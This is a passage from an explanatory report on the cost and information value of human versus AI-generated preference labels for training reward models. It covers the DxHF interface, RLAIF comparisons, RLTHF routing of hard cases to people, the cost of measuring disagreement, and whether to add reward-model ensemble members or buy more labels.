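| Labels, each 70% accurate | Total information |
|---|---|
| One label | 0.16 |
| Three on the same pair, majority vote | 0.32 |
| Three on the same pair, keeping the vote count | 0.37 |
| Three on different pairs | 0.48 |

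Keeping the vote count helps because a unanimous vote is 93% accurate, while a two-to-one vote is only 70% accurate. Labelling three different pairs still gives more information. But once preparing a pair costs more than about half as much as labelling it, three labels on one pair give more information per dollar than single labels on separate pairs. Expert projects in which each question takes hours to write could easily pass that point.

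Repeated labels also show how reliable annotators are, without an answer key. Two annotators with accuracy p agree with probability a = p² + (1 − p)², so 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)², and the agreement rate directly gives the information per label. Coste and colleagues give a range of 60–75% agreement for real annotators, which corresponds to 0.20–0.50. In a small check by Banerjee and colleagues, two of the researchers agreed on 80% of 50 helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of 50 summary comparisons. By this measure, a helpfulness label carried three times as much information as a summary label.

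This analysis assumes that errors are random and independent, that the pairs are close and equally informative, and that a minute of work has a fixed price. It fails when errors follow a pattern. If annotators favour longer answers, more labels only strengthen the same preference in the reward model, and the annotators' agreement makes them look more reliable than they are. Sincere differences of opinion make annotators look less reliable, because they lower agreement even though nobody has made a mistake. The analysis also covers only what we can learn about the reward from labels, and a more accurate reward model doesn't always lead to a better policy.

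### Whether DxHF repays its extra time

DxHF, the interface that splits answers into claims, raised accuracy from 61.6% to 66.3% but added 18 seconds to each judgment. In the model, the higher accuracy nearly doubles the information per label, from 0.054 to 0.106. DxHF therefore gives more information per minute of work than the plain display if a plain comparison takes more than about 18.5 seconds. It probably does, because participants had to read two answers of at least five sentences each. If a plain comparison takes a minute, DxHF gives about 52% more information per minute.

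Shi and colleagues paid participants £6 for about half an hour, so the extra 18 seconds cost roughly six pence. Running the language models behind the interface adds to that cost.

The labels used as correct answers also contain errors. If those errors are random, they shrink the signal by the same factor for both interfaces and leave the ratio between the two unchanged. Uncertainty about the size of the accuracy gain matters more. If the true gain were one percentage point instead of 4.7, a plain comparison would have to take more than 100 seconds before DxHF was worth using. The model also doesn't account for any bias the interface might introduce.

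### Labels from a language model

A language model can compare answers for a small fraction of what a person costs. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that each comparison would cost $0.06 with a language model, using GPT-4's prices at the time and asking twice with the order of the answers swapped. A person would have cost $0.67, based on Google Cloud's per-word charge for annotation. The estimate left out the cost of training annotators, paying experts more and setting up the language model.

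Prices have since fallen further. Banerjee and colleagues paid about 1 cent for each helpfulness pair and 2 cents for each summary pair, including the cost of generating the text. Nearly all of that paid for querying the judge 32 times about each pair. In the hate-speech project, GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each.

Lee and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of label and used them to train policies, which people then judged. For summaries and helpfulness, the last two columns show how often people preferred the trained policy to the one it started from. For harmlessness, they show the share of answers that people considered harmless, which was 64% before this training.

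| Task | Reward-model accuracy, human labels | Reward-model accuracy, AI labels | Policy result, human labels | Policy result, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

Reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate than those trained on human labels on every task, but the policies trained with them were about as good for summaries and helpfulness and better for harmlessness. In direct comparisons on the first two tasks, people had no significant preference for either policy. The accuracy test favoured human labels because the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels.

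Reward-model accuracy can be misleading, as a further experiment by Lee and colleagues shows. When they gave the language model more detailed instructions and had it reason before labeling, its labels agreed with people's 78.0% of the time instead of 76.1%. The reward model trained on the new labels was less accurate (74.2% instead of 77.9%), yet people preferred the summaries from the policy trained with it 59% of the time.

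These experiments used the same number of labels from both sources. Banerjee and colleagues instead compared the sources at equal budgets. At their prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs. They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to imitate the preferred answers, then trained them on the comparisons with DPO. A language-model judge compared the models' answers with reference answers.

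At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as any human dataset. Human data beat the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only on helpfulness, for two of the three models. On summaries, synthetic data remained better, with a best win rate for Llama-3.1-8B of 72%, compared with 59% for human data.

Synthetic data stopped helping after a few hundred dollars of spending and sometimes made results worse. On helpfulness, Olmo-3-7B's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000. The researchers suspect that further examples added little because one small model had written all of them and one judge had labelled them.

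This fits Lambert's rule of thumb that human data has high noise but low bias. More labels can average out noise but not a bias they all share, so asking the same judge again doesn't remove its bias. On helpfulness, about 92% of the judge's 32 votes on a pair matched the majority. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, averaging 16 sampled judgments reduced agreement with people from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, perhaps because the random sampling led to worse reasoning.

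The equal-budget experiment is better evidence about datasets than about who should label them, because the synthetic and human datasets contain different answers and the models learned to imitate those answers. In one human dataset, preferences were inferred from votes on Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse. Another dataset used instructed annotators and answers written by assistants, and results improved steadily as it grew. The judge may also favour the style of model-written data. It agreed with the two researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but they checked only 50 comparisons per task.

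### Sending only the hard cases to people

Developers can also let a language model label most pairs and ask people about the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this in rounds:

1. A language model labels every pair, following a task description, principles and a few examples.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and scores the same pairs. The software ranks the pairs by how strongly the scores support the labels.
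3. The software keeps the labels with the strongest support. People check a tiny sample of these, less than 0.1% of the data, to make sure that the language model has broadly understood the task.
4. Where the scores strongly contradict a label, the software reverses it without asking anyone.
5. People label pairs from the uncertain region next to the reversed ones, and the reward model trains again on their answers and the labels it supports most strongly.

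On HH-RLHF and a dataset of Reddit summaries, the resulting labels were about as accurate as full human annotation but took only 6–7% of the human work. Language models trained on them did better than those trained on the fully human-labelled data. The researchers credit careful data selection.

Labelling 100,000 pairs by hand would cost $130,000 at $1.30 each. Labelling all of them with a language model at 1 cent each, and also labelling 7% by hand, would cost about $10,100. The real saving would be smaller, because people need longer for hard pairs, and developers have to organize several rounds of labelling.

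*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a similar division of labour on a larger scale. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and automatic methods that built on their work handled tens of millions more. According to the paper, human effort produced most of the improvement, though it went into only a couple of percent of the final data. Developers can also route hard cases from one model to another. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model for most outputs and a judge that needs more compute for the uncertain ones.

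Simply mixing the two kinds of label has worked less well. Lee and colleagues found no gain from adding AI labels to human ones. Banerjee and colleagues divided $13,000 between the two sources, and the mixture almost never beat the better source alone. Even when 95% of the money went to human data, synthetic pairs outnumbered human ones by about seven to one. In *RLTHF*, by contrast, people corrected the labels most likely to be wrong, which may explain why a small number of human labels had such a large effect.

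### The price of recording disagreement

Studies of AI labels mostly test whether a language model can reproduce one preferred answer per pair, so they don't show whether it can reproduce disagreement among people. A single judge applies much the same taste to every pair, even if the prompts come from varied imaginary users, as in Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic data. The PRISM-X study showed that a language model can predict average popularity fairly well and still often miss an individual's favourite.

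Routing has a similar weakness. The method in *RLTHF* assumes that each pair has one correct preference. People can disagree about a pair even when the reward model is confident about it, but if the software classifies the pair as easy, nobody asks the minority who disagree with the language model.

Measuring such divisions requires many opinions on the same answers, which is costly and a poor choice under the information model. *Community Alignment* has at least ten judgments on each of 2,582 prompts. At $1.30 per judgment, ten for each prompt would cost about $34,000, enough to buy one judgment on each of 25,820 prompts. Ten judgments also give only a rough estimate of how people are divided. If people are evenly split, the share found in a random sample of ten has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so a 7–3 result could easily come from a population without a majority. Sampling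 100 people would reduce the standard error to 5 points but cost ten times as much.

### More labels or more reward models

An ensemble needs no extra labels if its members all train on the same ones. Coste and colleagues found that more training data improved final gold scores for both best-of-n and PPO. Using an ensemble improved them further, so extra members did not simply replace extra labels.

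New human labels cost much more than another ensemble member. Coste and colleagues trained on comparisons for 46,000 prompts. Buying that many new comparisons from people would cost about $60,000 at $1.30 each, while another ensemble member may need only about an hour of fine-tuning, as in Fu and Xue's tests. Developers who already have enough labels for a good reward model would therefore usually do better to train a few more members before buying more labels.

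That advice has a limit, since a fifth ensemble member added little in the experiments of Coste and colleagues. Beyond that point, money is probably better spent on more labels. Large reward models also strengthen the case for buying labels, because every separate member has to score every output during training. Coste and colleagues did not compare the two options at equal cost, and their labels came from a gold model, so their results don't show exactly when to switch.

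Unlike extra ensemble members, more labels can also correct errors that all members share because they have seen too few examples of some kind of output. If the shared errors come from the annotators' habits, developers need different annotators, better working conditions or a different question to ask them.

Measuring how much error the ensemble members share is comparatively cheap, since about 200 items were enough for a stable estimate in Kohli's study. Asking ten people about each of 200 pairs of outputs from a trained policy would take 2,000 judgments. At the same price, that would cost about $2,600, less than a twentieth of the cost of doubling the training data.
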